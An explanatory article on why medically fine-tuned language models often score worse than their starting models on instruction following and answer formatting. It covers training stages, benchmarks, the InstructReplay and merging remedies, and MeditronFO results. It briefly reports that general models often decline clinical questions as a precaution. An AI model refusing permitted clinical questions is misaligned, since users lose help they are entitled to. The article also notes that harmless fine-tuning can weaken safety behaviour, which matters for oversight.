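# Why medically fine-tuned language models can score worse than general models on instruction following and formatting

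## What medical fine-tuning is and what the tests measure

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies and research groups build most of these models for general use. Some groups train an existing model further on medical papers, clinical guidelines or exam questions, hoping to make it better at medical work. The result is a medical model, and the exact version they began with is its starting model. A general model is one that has had no separate stage of medical training.

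Developers judge medical models largely by tests that software marks. A medical model sometimes scores lower on these tests than the general model it was fine-tuned from, in some cases because the software cannot read its answers.

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) trained six general models on the same collection of medical questions and answers and tested each one before and after. One of them, EuroLLM-9B, fell from 73.9% to 66.0% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Some of that fall may reflect answer format rather than medical knowledge, because the marking software looked for an option letter after the word "Answer" and counted any response without one as wrong. It found a letter in every PubMedQA response from the starting model, but found none in 7.8% of the medical model's responses. If those responses were right as often as the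 readable ones, the medical model would have scored about 71.6% and most of the fall would disappear, but we can't assume they were. Across four exam sets, EuroLLM-9B's average fell by 0.15 points after medical training under this strict marking, a change too small to tell from zero. It rose by 1.70 points when the software also accepted other clear statements of the answer.

*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Pator gave several models the medication records of 200 synthetic patients, laid out in four ways, and asked for only a JSON array (a list in a fixed, machine-readable notation) of the drugs each patient was currently taking. Answers were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed drugs that were correct with the share of correct drugs that were listed. Mistral-7B, a general model, reached 0.91 with its best layout.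 BioMistral-7B, a medical model descended from Mistral, scored 0 with all four, and in each layout the software failed to parse 197 or 198 of the 200 outputs. Most were incoherent text, and many of the rest repeated the prompt. This is a single-author experiment on compressed (4-bit) copies of the models, and it leaves some doubt about which release of Mistral was used for comparison. It is good evidence that a medical model can fail entirely to produce the required format, but weaker evidence that medical training alone caused the failure.

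Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026), who develop medical models that read scans as well as text, write in *ClinFusion* that training on a specialised domain often degrades instruction following. They regard instruction following as a precondition for testing anything else.

### How a model is trained, and where the medicine goes in

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the model's weights so that each token becomes more probable given the ones before it. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

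−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over every position t.

A pretrained-only model continues the text it is given. If the text is an exam question, the model may answer it or write another question, because exam papers often contain many questions in a row.

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts, pair each with the answer the model should give, and train on the pairs. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, except that it usually covers only the answer's tokens. Preference training often follows. People or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and it largely determines the length, tone and layout of a model's answers and when the model stops.

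Developers can add medical training at any stage of a model's training. Continued pretraining repeats the first stage on raw medical text, such as journal articles, with no prompts or answers in it. Supervised fine-tuning uses medical questions paired with example answers. Some developers do one, some do both, and a few add preference training at the end.

Post-training also sets a chat template. The model receives a conversation as one string of tokens, and the template uses special markers to show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply each begin and end. Model families use different markers. If a developer fine-tunes with one template and an evaluator prompts with another, or with none, the model gets input unlike what it trained on, and it may ramble, fail to stop, or continue writing the user's message. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues kept each starting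 model's native template to preserve the earlier instruction training. A missing template can also produce repeated prompts like those in Pator's experiment, although Pator attributes them to forgetting.

### The main medical models and what they had to lose

Six families of medical model recur in the research.

Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL and its partners, is the clearest case of continued pretraining. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (*MEDITRON-70B*, 2023) trained Llama-2, a general model from Meta, on a 48.1-billion-token mixture of PubMed papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. About 1% of the mixture was general text, included as replay to help the model keep older knowledge. They then fine-tuned separate copies on the training questions of individual exams. Despite the shared name, the MeditronFO models of 2026 were made differently, by supervised fine-tuning on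 about 534,000 medical examples.

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) also used continued pretraining to build BioMistral, but on a smaller scale, with 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of open research papers.

OpenBioLLM is a pair of models built on Meta's Llama 3, whose developers have not disclosed the medical training data.

Med42 comes from the Abu Dhabi company M42. For *Med42-v2*, Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 models on clinical data and then applied several stages of preference training, partly because general models often decline clinical questions as a precaution.

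*The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) describes three steps in building the Beta version of the Aloe models: instruction tuning on medical data, model merging (combining the weights of separate models), and alignment with human preferences.

MedGemma is Google's family of medical models, built on its general model Gemma 3. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a post-training stage in which the model first learns from a larger instruction-tuned model's answers to medical questions and the probabilities behind them, then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The 27-billion-parameter text model had only this stage. The 4-billion-parameter model, which also reads images, first went through further pretraining on data that included medical images.

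For instruction following, whether the starting model could already follow instructions matters as much as the medical data. A model that could may lose some of that ability in medical training. But if a model that was only pretrained gives poorly structured answers after medical training, it hasn't forgotten anything, because it had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, matched ten medical language models with their exact starting models. The table gives their pairings for the families above and adds the MeditronFO models.

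| Medical model | Starting model | Instruction-tuned at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B and 70B | Llama-2-7B and 70B | No |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Yes |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3-8B | No |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Yes |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama-2-70B | No |
| Med42-v2-8B and 70B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 70B-Instruct | Yes |
| MeditronFO (six models) | Instruction-tuned Apertus, OLMo-2, EuroLLM and Gemma 3 | Yes |

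Models in the same family can differ, as the two OpenBioLLM rows show. A "No" in the last column also doesn't mean that the finished model can't follow instructions. The training data for Med42-v1 included general conversations and question-and-answer material, which can teach a model to follow instructions from scratch. The original Meditron had no such general training stage, and *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) attributes Meditron-7B's many unreadable exam answers to this. MedGemma is harder to classify because Google added the medical material to the same post-training process that teaches Gemma 3 to follow instructions.

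Published accounts confuse models that never had instruction tuning with models that lost instruction-following behaviour, partly because "base model" can mean either the model that fine-tuning starts from or one that has only been pretrained. Pator lists BioMistral as a model without instruction tuning, but elsewhere in the same paper attributes its failure to the loss of instruction-following behaviour. Only the second account fits the training history, since Labrak and colleagues state that they started from the Instruct version of Mistral.

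In *MedGUIDE*, a test of whether models follow cancer-treatment guidelines, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) suspected that medical models struggled partly because most are built on older general models, such as Llama-2, which were weaker at following instructions. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not compare each medical model with the general model it was built on.

### Three ways a response can fail

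Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a clinic note in at most fifty words, without the patient's name. If the model returns two paragraphs that begin with the name, it has not followed the instructions, even if the summary is accurate.

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which deficiency causes scurvy, with vitamin C as option B, and the prompt tells the model to finish with the word "Answer" and a single letter. The model writes only that scurvy comes from a lack of ascorbic acid. A doctor would accept this as correct, but a program searching for a letter would find none.

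If the model had written "Answer: D", where option D was vitamin D, its answer would have been wrong but in the required format. The program would have read it and correctly marked it wrong.

Instruction following covers everything the prompt asks for, including length and content. Format compliance is the part that concerns the output's shape. The scurvy question tests both format compliance and medical knowledge. The ascorbic acid response and the vitamin D response would usually both score zero on an exam, although only the vitamin D response shows a gap in medical knowledge. In practice, a response that the software cannot read may also be medically wrong or contain no answer.

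### Medical exam sets

Three collections of exam-style questions dominate the field, and Labrak and colleagues describe all three in detail.

MedQA follows the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Its questions average about 118 words and typically describe a patient before asking for a diagnosis or the next step. The test set has 1,273 questions and comes in versions with four or five answer options.

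MedMCQA contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams and covers about 2,400 topics in 21 subjects. The questions average only 14 words and rely more on recall. The answers to its official test questions are not public, so evaluators generally use the 4,183 validation questions instead.

Each PubMedQA item gives the model the abstract of a research paper and a question about it, which the model must answer with yes, no or maybe. Experts labelled 1,000 of these items, and evaluators usually test on 500 of them. Much of the information the model needs is in the abstract, so PubMedQA tests reading as much as stored medical knowledge.

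To score a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can extract the chosen option from the model's written response or compare the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. Formatting errors can affect the score only with the first method, because the second doesn't require a written response.

All three sets also come with training questions, which developers of medical models use freely. The training mixtures for MedGemma and MeditronFO both include questions from all three. A medical model may therefore have been trained on many examples of the exam's layout, and part of any gain in its score can come from learning the format of the answers.

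### IFEval

IFEval requires almost no medical knowledge. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, including a given keyword three times, producing an exact number of bullet points, answering entirely in lowercase, or wrapping the whole output in JSON. The tasks are everyday requests, such as naming a time zone. Zhou and colleagues attached one to three instructions to each basic request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and then checked each prompt by hand.

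The test measures accuracy in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose instructions are all obeyed, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions obeyed. A response that obeys two of three instructions scores zero on the first measure and two-thirds on the second.

Each unit has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring allows for harmless additions by letting the program delete the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is"), and the last line (often a closing pleasantry). The program tries every combination of these three edits, including none, and counts the instruction as followed if any of the eight resulting versions passes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can pass responses that don't follow the instruction. For example,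 a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once the program has deleted its first line.

IFEval does not check whether a response is true or useful. It also tests more than formatting, since many of its instructions concern keywords, length or language. A medical model could lose the ability to avoid commas and still end every exam answer with a clear option letter, so a lower IFEval score does not by itself predict unreadable exam answers.

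### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to how people use these models. It contains 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the literature survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The model being tested writes a free response to each conversation, and a second model, the grader, checks that response against criteria that physicians wrote. For a conversation about chest pain, a criterion might be that the response tells the person to call an ambulance.

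The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes, including accuracy, completeness, communication quality and instruction following. An evaluator can therefore see whether a model lost points for its medical content or for how it handled the request. The Hard subset contains 1,000 of the more difficult conversations.

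The test has no option letter to extract, so a sound answer cannot score zero just because the letter is missing. The grader is the weak point. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1, while Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Google's Gemma-4-31B and found it more lenient than GPT-4.1 on some kinds of criterion and stricter on others. They concluded that no single correction could make the two graders' scores comparable, and they compare models only when the same grader has marked both.

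## How medical fine-tuning weakens instruction following

Medical fine-tuning can make a model worse at following instructions even when every training answer is correct and well written. The training loss measures only how well the model reproduces those answers, so the model's other behaviour can change without affecting the loss.

### What the loss leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning usually applies the pretraining loss, known as cross-entropy, to the answer's tokens alone. For a question x and a reference answer y of L tokens, it is

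−(1/L) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), summed over the tokens of the answer.

The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the reference answer a probability of 1, and it grows as the answer becomes less probable. Suppose the question asks what causes scurvy and the reference answer is "Vitamin C deficiency". The loss depends on the probability of "Vitamin", then of "C" after "Vitamin", and so on up to the marker that ends the reply. It doesn't measure how well the model would write a letter, fill in a JSON form or keep to fifty words, so it can stay the same even if the model becomes unable to do any of these things.

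At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's current probability, minus 1 if it is the reference token. A training step therefore raises the reference token's score and lowers every other score, with the largest reductions for the tokens that had the highest probabilities. Before this training, a general model might have opened its scurvy answer with a full sentence and gone on to describe the symptoms. Training on the three-word answer makes that opening less likely, and after "deficiency" it makes anything except stopping less likely, even though neither the full sentence nor the description of symptoms was a medical mistake.

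Fine-tuning trains the model's predictions only on the tokens in the training answers, but it changes weights that the model uses for everything it writes. The medical questions also usually use the same chat template as other requests, so a habit of answering briefly can easily spread to requests unrelated to medicine.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* that training on domain data alone gives a model no direct signal to preserve its behaviour outside the domain, so that behaviour may drift. In their medical test, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small general model, on MedMCQA questions with a single option letter as the target. Its MedMCQA accuracy rose from 63.2% to 75.8%, but its mean score on three general tests of knowledge, common sense and school science fell from 58.1 to 51.7. None of the three measures instruction following,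 so the result shows damage outside medicine but not how much of it involved formatting.

An older experiment comes closer to testing instruction following. In *Fine-Tuning Medical Language Models for Enhanced Long-Contextual Understanding and Domain Expertise*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models Chinese medical exams as open-book tests. Each prompt contained the knowledge needed to answer the question, and the model had to use only that material and output the correct option directly. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen1.5, a general model, on mixtures of general and medical questions and answers. As the medical share rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell by 3.0 to 5.3 points depending on model size, though it did not fall at every step.

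Finished medical models did worse on the same exams. HuatuoGPT-II, which Yang and colleagues considered the strongest of the six on medical ability, scored 4.73%. Random guessing would score far higher on single-answer questions, so many of its responses probably contained no usable option.

### Three small models trained on new facts

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured the loss of instruction following in a controlled setting. They took three instruction-tuned general models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) and trained one copy of each on energy and engineering and another on biomedical research, for six trained models in total. The biomedical data came from articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models had been released. Each domain supplied 9,600 question-answer pairs, and training passed over them once, in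 300 steps of 32 pairs.

A typical biomedical question was how a nanoparticle form of the drug simvastatin affected the volume of brain damage after a stroke, compared with simvastatin alone. Another 512 questions per domain tested the taught facts in new wording, without the source text. Three judge models voted on whether each of these answers contained the core fact.

Training raised the share of new questions the models answered correctly by an average of 15.2 percentage points across the six settings. The table shows percentages before and after training for the three biomedical runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 reasoning tasks.

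| Starting model | New biomedical questions | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 16.2 → 37.1 | 70.8 → 9.2 | 73.7 → 18.1 | 59.3 → 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.6 → 37.1 | 80.8 → 47.5 | 66.3 → 50.7 | 71.6 → 74.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.1 → 37.1 | 68.3 → 33.3 | 73.7 → 3.7 | 71.6 → 69.5 |

Across all six settings, IFEval accuracy fell by an average of 44.9 points, and the smallest fall was 33.3 points. Scores fell by 28.0 points on mathematics, 36.0 on BIG-Bench Hard and 30.5 on programming. All four of these tests required the models to write an answer. MMLU, which used likelihood scoring and required no writing, fell by only 0.4 points.

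The fine-tuned models also wrote much shorter responses. The median response to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20, and the median solution to a mathematics problem fell from 242 words to 42. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the starting models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

In one IFEval prompt, the user asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in lowercase, urging them to vote. Before biomedical training, SmolLM3 wrote 155 words and met the requirement. Afterward it replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The message is right, but it is one sentence rather than a letter, and the capital P breaks the lowercase rule. The reply has the same form as the biomedical data, which consisted of short, conventionally capitalised statements and included nothing about letters or voting.

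Shorter answers explain little of the loss. They fail instructions to write 400 words, but the pass rate on IFEval's length instructions fell by only 11 points. The pass rate fell by 55 points or more on instructions about structure or specific content, such as a required format, opening or ending.

Shi and colleagues also compared 60 models trained with standard fine-tuning or one of nine alternatives. Methods that shortened a model's IFEval responses more also tended to reduce its accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Among questions the starting model had answered correctly, failures were rarest when the new response was within 25% of the original length, and far more common when it was much shorter or much longer. The change in length therefore seems to reflect a broader departure from how the starting model answered.

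Much of such a loss can come from format, as results on BIG-Bench Hard show. After training, the number of responses in which the scoring software found no answer, and so gave no credit, rose from 96 to 721 of 1,620 (6% to 45%), while correct answers fell from 1,154 to 571. Format does not explain the whole loss, because accuracy also fell among the responses the software could read, from about 76% to 64%. That comparison is rough, since the readable responses after training may come from an easier or harder mix of questions.

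The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to the best-known medical models, because the three models were small, the training was brief, and one-sentence answers are an extreme target. Medical developers often train on longer explanations, and their models don't always become terse. The MeditronFO models, for example, lose IFEval points while writing longer answers than before. More generally, fine-tuning moves a model toward the length, style and structure of its training answers, so its answers get shorter when the training answers are short.

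### What the remedies show about the cause

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it should prevent the damage if the damage came simply from changing too many of them. It freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

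In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, LoRA roughly halved the loss of general ability but also prevented most of the learning. Scores on the five general benchmarks fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA and 28.1 with standard fine-tuning, counting any gain as zero. Scores on new questions rose by 5.1 points with LoRA and 15.2 with standard fine-tuning. LoRA therefore lost more general ability for each point of new knowledge. Shi and colleagues did not tune each method separately, so better settings might improve this ratio.

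Changing the wording of the training answers worked better. In one comparison, the starting model rewrote the domain answers in its own words and was then trained on them. The average decline shrank to 11.5 points, and the models still gained 12.7 points on the new questions. The facts were largely the same, so much of the damage must have come from how the original answers were written. Even with rewriting, though, SmolLM3's IFEval score fell from 70.8% to 20.0% after training on the biomedical data.

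The method that gives the paper its name, InstructReplay, adds the missing term to the loss. Before any domain training, the starting model answers 9,600 general prompts, divided equally among instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. Training then minimises

domain loss + 0.25 × replay loss.

The replay loss compares the two models at every position in the saved answers. If the starting model gives token v the probability p₀(v) and the model in training gives it p(v), the penalty at that position is

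Σ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p(v)], summed over all tokens v.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities is zero when they match and increases as they become more different. Each training step uses equal numbers of domain answers and replayed answers.

The average decline shrank from 28.1 points to 2.4, while the gain on new questions stayed at 15.5. In the voting example, SmolLM3 again wrote a full letter in lowercase, this time 195 words long.

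Shi and colleagues then varied what the extra term kept from changing. All versions below gained 14.0 to 15.7 points on the new questions, so they differ mainly in what they lost.

| What the extra term kept stable | IFEval change (points) | Response length compared with the starting model | Average decline on five benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard fine-tuning) | −44.9 | 11% | 28.1 |
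| Probabilities on the domain answers | −43.3 | 19% | 20.6 |
| Probabilities on text generated with no prompt or chat template | −14.2 | 62% | 9.2 |
| The dataset's own answers to general prompts | −7.4 | 74% | 7.5 |
| The model's answers to general prompts, copied token by token | −4.0 | 82% | 3.1 |
| Probabilities on the model's answers to general prompts (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 85% | 2.4 |

Practice at replying to instructions protected the model's instruction following. Keeping the model close to its original behavior on the domain answers barely helped its IFEval score. That version constrained only about a tenth as many positions as InstructReplay, because the domain answers are short, but the version with unprompted text constrained exactly as many and its score still fell far more than InstructReplay's.

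The form of the loss mattered much less. Copying the model's saved answers token by token did nearly as well as matching the full probabilities. This is expected mathematically, because if the saved token was drawn from the starting model's probabilities, it gives the same gradient, on average, as matching the full probabilities.

Shi and colleagues estimated how much of each difference in the table could be noise from the particular test questions. They used a score that subtracts the general decline from the new knowledge gained. InstructReplay's advantage over unprompted text exceeded this noise in four of the six settings. Its advantage over the dataset's answers did so in only two, and its advantage over token-by-token copying in none. The evidence for replaying instructions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model must write the replayed answers itself.

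A formatting accident in the dataset shows how readily a model picks up surface features of its training data. In the collection, 986 of the 1,920 academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, a pair of markers with nothing between them. After training on these answers, SmolLM3 had about a 30% probability of starting its reply to an MMLU question with the opening marker, up from practically zero before training.

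Li and colleagues reached a compatible result without any general prompts. They trained one copy of the model on the domain, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A second copy then generated its own answers to domain questions and was trained on the first copy's probabilities at each token. For MedMCQA, accuracy was 74.2%, 1.6 points below ordinary fine-tuning, but the general mean was 56.7 instead of 51.7. In the finance version, training on reference answers lowered general ability by 8.7 points, while training on text the model had written itself lowered it by 2.6. Both studies suggest that much of the problem comes from the mismatch between the reference answers and the model's own way of writing.

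Neither study shows that replay or self-generated text preserves every ability. InstructReplay's replayed prompts cover the same broad skills as the benchmarks used to test it, including instruction following, mathematics and code. Shi and colleagues did not test safety behaviour or very long inputs.

Developers can also add general data after the medical training, but the results are less predictable. When Yang and colleagues gave six finished medical models a second round of fine-tuning on general questions and answers, HuatuoGPT-II gained 13.5 points on the open-book exams. PULSE hardly changed, and DISC-MedLLM, which had been one of the better performers, lost 4.8 points.

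### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining has a similar effect for a different reason. Every token of a paper or web page counts toward the loss, so the model is trained to continue documents. If the starting model was instruction-tuned, it trains on billions of tokens without a single example of following instructions. A model that was only pretrained has no instruction tuning to lose, but the new text can still make it harder to prompt.

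Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied this second case outside medicine in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared versions of the general model Qwen2.5 that its developers had further pretrained on code or mathematics with the pretrained-only models they started from. They counted the questions that the starting model got right and the specialised model got wrong, then subtracted the number they would expect from lucky guesses. By this measure, forgetting was low to moderate, and slightly lower in larger models.

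Harmon and colleagues read the errors by hand and found that the models followed constraints and formats less closely. For example, when asked in a chat template who was president of the United States, a coding model might answer and then continue into code that often contained further answers. This makes it hard for software to extract the intended answer. Since the starting models had only been pretrained, these errors show a model reverting to the kind of document it was most recently trained on.

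In the same study, Harmon and colleagues found similar errors in models fine-tuned on worked solutions to coding problems, this time starting from instruction-tuned models. When the options in a multiple-choice question were themselves numbers, some models gave the number instead of the letter the prompt asked for. Others put their answers inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues concluded that the amount of forgetting they measured in these models depended heavily on how they extracted the answers.

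The closest medical example is DeFineMed, a family of German models described in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026). Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues filtered a large collection of German web pages down to 7.3 million medical documents (5.1 billion words). They then continued pretraining three instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, for two passes over the filtered text.

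Training raised average accuracy on four German medical exam sets from 49.7% to 56.3% for Mistral-7B, from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71.9% to 73.5% for Mistral-Small-24B. Doll and colleagues write that the models also lost instruction-following abilities, so they left the freshly trained versions out of their comparison of written answers, which required those abilities. They did not measure the loss with IFEval or a similar test, so it is their judgement.

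Most of the general benchmarks used to look for such trade-offs test knowledge or common sense. GSM8K, one of these benchmarks, consists of school mathematics problems that models normally solve in writing. On a German version, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 65.0% to 53.8%, while Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.2% to 63.4%. Mistral's lower score could reflect weaker reasoning as easily as weaker format compliance.

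### Merging a medical model with its starting model

Doll and colleagues tried to repair the damage by model merging. The medical model and its starting model have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Software can combine each pair into a new model without further training. The simplest merge is a weighted average:

merged weights = (1 − t) × starting weights + t × medical weights.

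At t = 0 the result is the starting model, and at t = 1 it is the medical model. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps most of the medical knowledge and recovers most of the instruction following.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between the two sets of weights in place of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between them, treated as vectors, then

merged weights = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × starting weights + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × medical weights.

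A straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the average of their lengths. Interpolating along the arc avoids this shrinkage. The two methods give almost the same result when the angle between the vectors is small.

DeFineMed varied t by layer type and depth. In the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, t went from 0 at the input end of the model to 1 at the output end, rising and falling in between. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the pattern was reversed. The remaining weights were blended evenly.

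DARE, short for "drop and rescale", starts from the differences between the medical model's weights and the starting model's weights. It sets a random fraction p of those differences to zero, multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), and adds them back to the starting model. If p is 0.9, DARE removes nine in ten changes and makes the rest ten times as large, so the expected total change stays the same. The method relies on many of the changes being redundant. Developers can combine it with other merging methods. Labrak and colleagues released a DARE version of BioMistral, which other groups have since tried on clinical tasks.

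In DeFineMed, merging kept the medical gains and raised average exam accuracy slightly further for all three models, to 56.5%, 65.3% and 74.9%. Doll and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of written answers to German medical questions. The merged Qwen2.5-7B beat its starting model in 66% of comparisons and lost in 33%. Against the much larger Mistral-Small-24B, it won 31% of comparisons, while its starting model had won 9%. At 24 billion parameters, however, the starting model beat its merged medical version.

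These comparisons show that the merged 7-billion-parameter models could perform competitively in a chat format. They don't measure how much merging restored instruction following, because the unmerged versions were not included. Doll and colleagues describe the restoration as partial in one place and successful in others.

The merged models also had new faults, which merging either introduced or failed to remove. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge, Doll and colleagues found unexpected switching between languages in 207 of 216 answers from the merged Mistral-7B, compared with 12 from its starting model. The merged Qwen2.5-7B showed no such increase. Both merged 7-billion-parameter models left out fewer important details than before but were more often needlessly long. Doll and colleagues attribute the wordiness to the long web documents used in training, whose effect merging did not fully counteract.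 In InstructReplay, by contrast, one-sentence training answers produced one-sentence replies. The cause of the language switching is less clear, since it could be the pretraining, the merge or both.

Results outside medicine are less encouraging. Harmon and colleagues merged three specialised code and reasoning models with earlier checkpoints. Even a small share of the earlier weights made two of the models perform worse, one of them severely, while the third improved slightly overall. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the models in each pair may have become too different for merging to work, and that two checkpoints may be too few to merge.

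### Are the abilities hidden or erased?

A medical model that ignores a format may have lost the ability to produce it, in which case it needs more training. It may also still have the ability but no longer use it in response to an ordinary request, and a better prompt can then restore the format.

Several findings suggest that medical fine-tuning leaves much of the original model intact. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, MMLU scores hardly changed, so the models could still show general knowledge when scoring did not depend on writing. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared medical models from three families with the models they came from. Largely the same internal units were active when both processed biomedical articles, and the weights remained very similar. Small internal changes can still have large effects on a response,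 since the probability of a single token can determine whether a model stops after one sentence or writes a whole letter.

Prompting provides more direct evidence that the code-trained models could still produce the required format. Harmon and colleagues found that the models strayed from it less with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question. The same paper summarises 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning distorts how a model identifies its task more than it erases the ability to do it. On this account, a biomedically trained model treats the request for a letter as another short factual question.

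Safety behaviour also depends on context. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models fine-tuned on harmless tasks became much less safe on prompts laid out like the training prompts, but mostly stayed safe when the prompts had a different layout that included a safety instruction.

This explanation does not fully account for the BIG-Bench Hard results. Every prompt in that test contained three worked examples, yet after standard fine-tuning the software still could not read 45% of the responses. Phi-4-mini, trained on the biomedical articles, scored 3.7% even with those examples. Either the ability was gone or the new habit was too strong for three examples to overcome.

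Even when a repair restores instruction following, it's unclear whether the medical model had kept the skill or lost it. Merging puts back part of the starting model, so a merged model may follow instructions because of the restored weights rather than because the medical model had kept the skill. A second round of general fine-tuning could bring back an ability the model still had or teach it again. InstructReplay prevents the loss during training, so its success is little evidence of what remains in a model whose instruction following has already declined.

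The evidence suggests that general knowledge mostly survives medical fine-tuning, and that examples can restore some format compliance, but not reliably. A cleaner test, which none of these experiments included, would give a medical model and its starting model the same IFEval-style instructions with no examples, then a few, then many.

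## How much instruction following medical models lose

In a simpler comparison, researchers gave several recent medical models and their starting models the same IFEval prompts. The results range from no measurable change to a 31-point drop. Most of these results come from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, who trained six starting models on the same medical questions and answers, so differences among those six must come from the models or the training settings.

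### The MeditronFO training data

The collection holds 533,888 medical examples. About 196,000 are public exam questions and questions that people ask about their own health. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote the rest. Of these, about 185,000 imitate the public questions, 130,000 are multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, and 24,000 are short patient cases modelled on cases that clinicians designed to be tricky.

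gpt-oss-120b also wrote every answer. On multiple-choice questions, which make up about 89% of the final collection, it had up to eight attempts to reach the option marked correct. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which it never did. This filter removes many wrong answers, but it does nothing to make the remaining ones resemble what the starting model would have written. A model trained on the collection practises answering as gpt-oss-120b does, mostly on exam questions, and sees no general requests that might keep its other habits in use.

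Each model kept its own chat template, so a template change can't explain a later loss. The researchers also removed training examples that closely matched prompts from their tests, including IFEval.

### IFEval scores before and after

The scores below are strict and prompt-level. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

| Starting model | IFEval before (%) | IFEval after (%) | Change (points) | Passes over the data | Learning rate (millionths) |
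|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 70.1 | 38.6 | −31.4 | 1 | 10 |
| Apertus-70B | 63.4 | 42.9 | −20.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7 | 54.7 | −20.0 | 2 | 1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2 | 41.6 | −17.6 | 1 | 10 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2 | 65.6 | −5.5 | 2 | 10 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3 | 71.9 | +2.6 | 2 | 5 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

The average change is a loss of 15.4 points. Apertus-8B went from fully obeying about 379 of the 541 prompts to about 209.

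Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. If the two scores in each row were independent, a change would need to exceed about 5.7 points to be statistically significant. The real threshold is probably somewhat lower because both models answered the same prompts. The first four losses far exceed that threshold, EuroLLM-22B's loss is borderline, and OLMo-2's gain could easily be due to chance.

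That margin accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation between training runs. To check for that variation, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained Apertus-70B a second time. The second version scored 41.4%, so the loss is repeatable, at least for that model.

The training settings don't explain the pattern in any simple way. Gemma 3 was trained at one-tenth of Apertus's learning rate and still lost 20 points, while the two models that lost least both made two passes through the data. Size may help, since the larger model lost less in both the Apertus and EuroLLM families. The Apertus comparison is fairly well controlled because both models made one pass at the same learning rate. But Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, lost far more than the slightly smaller EuroLLM-22B.

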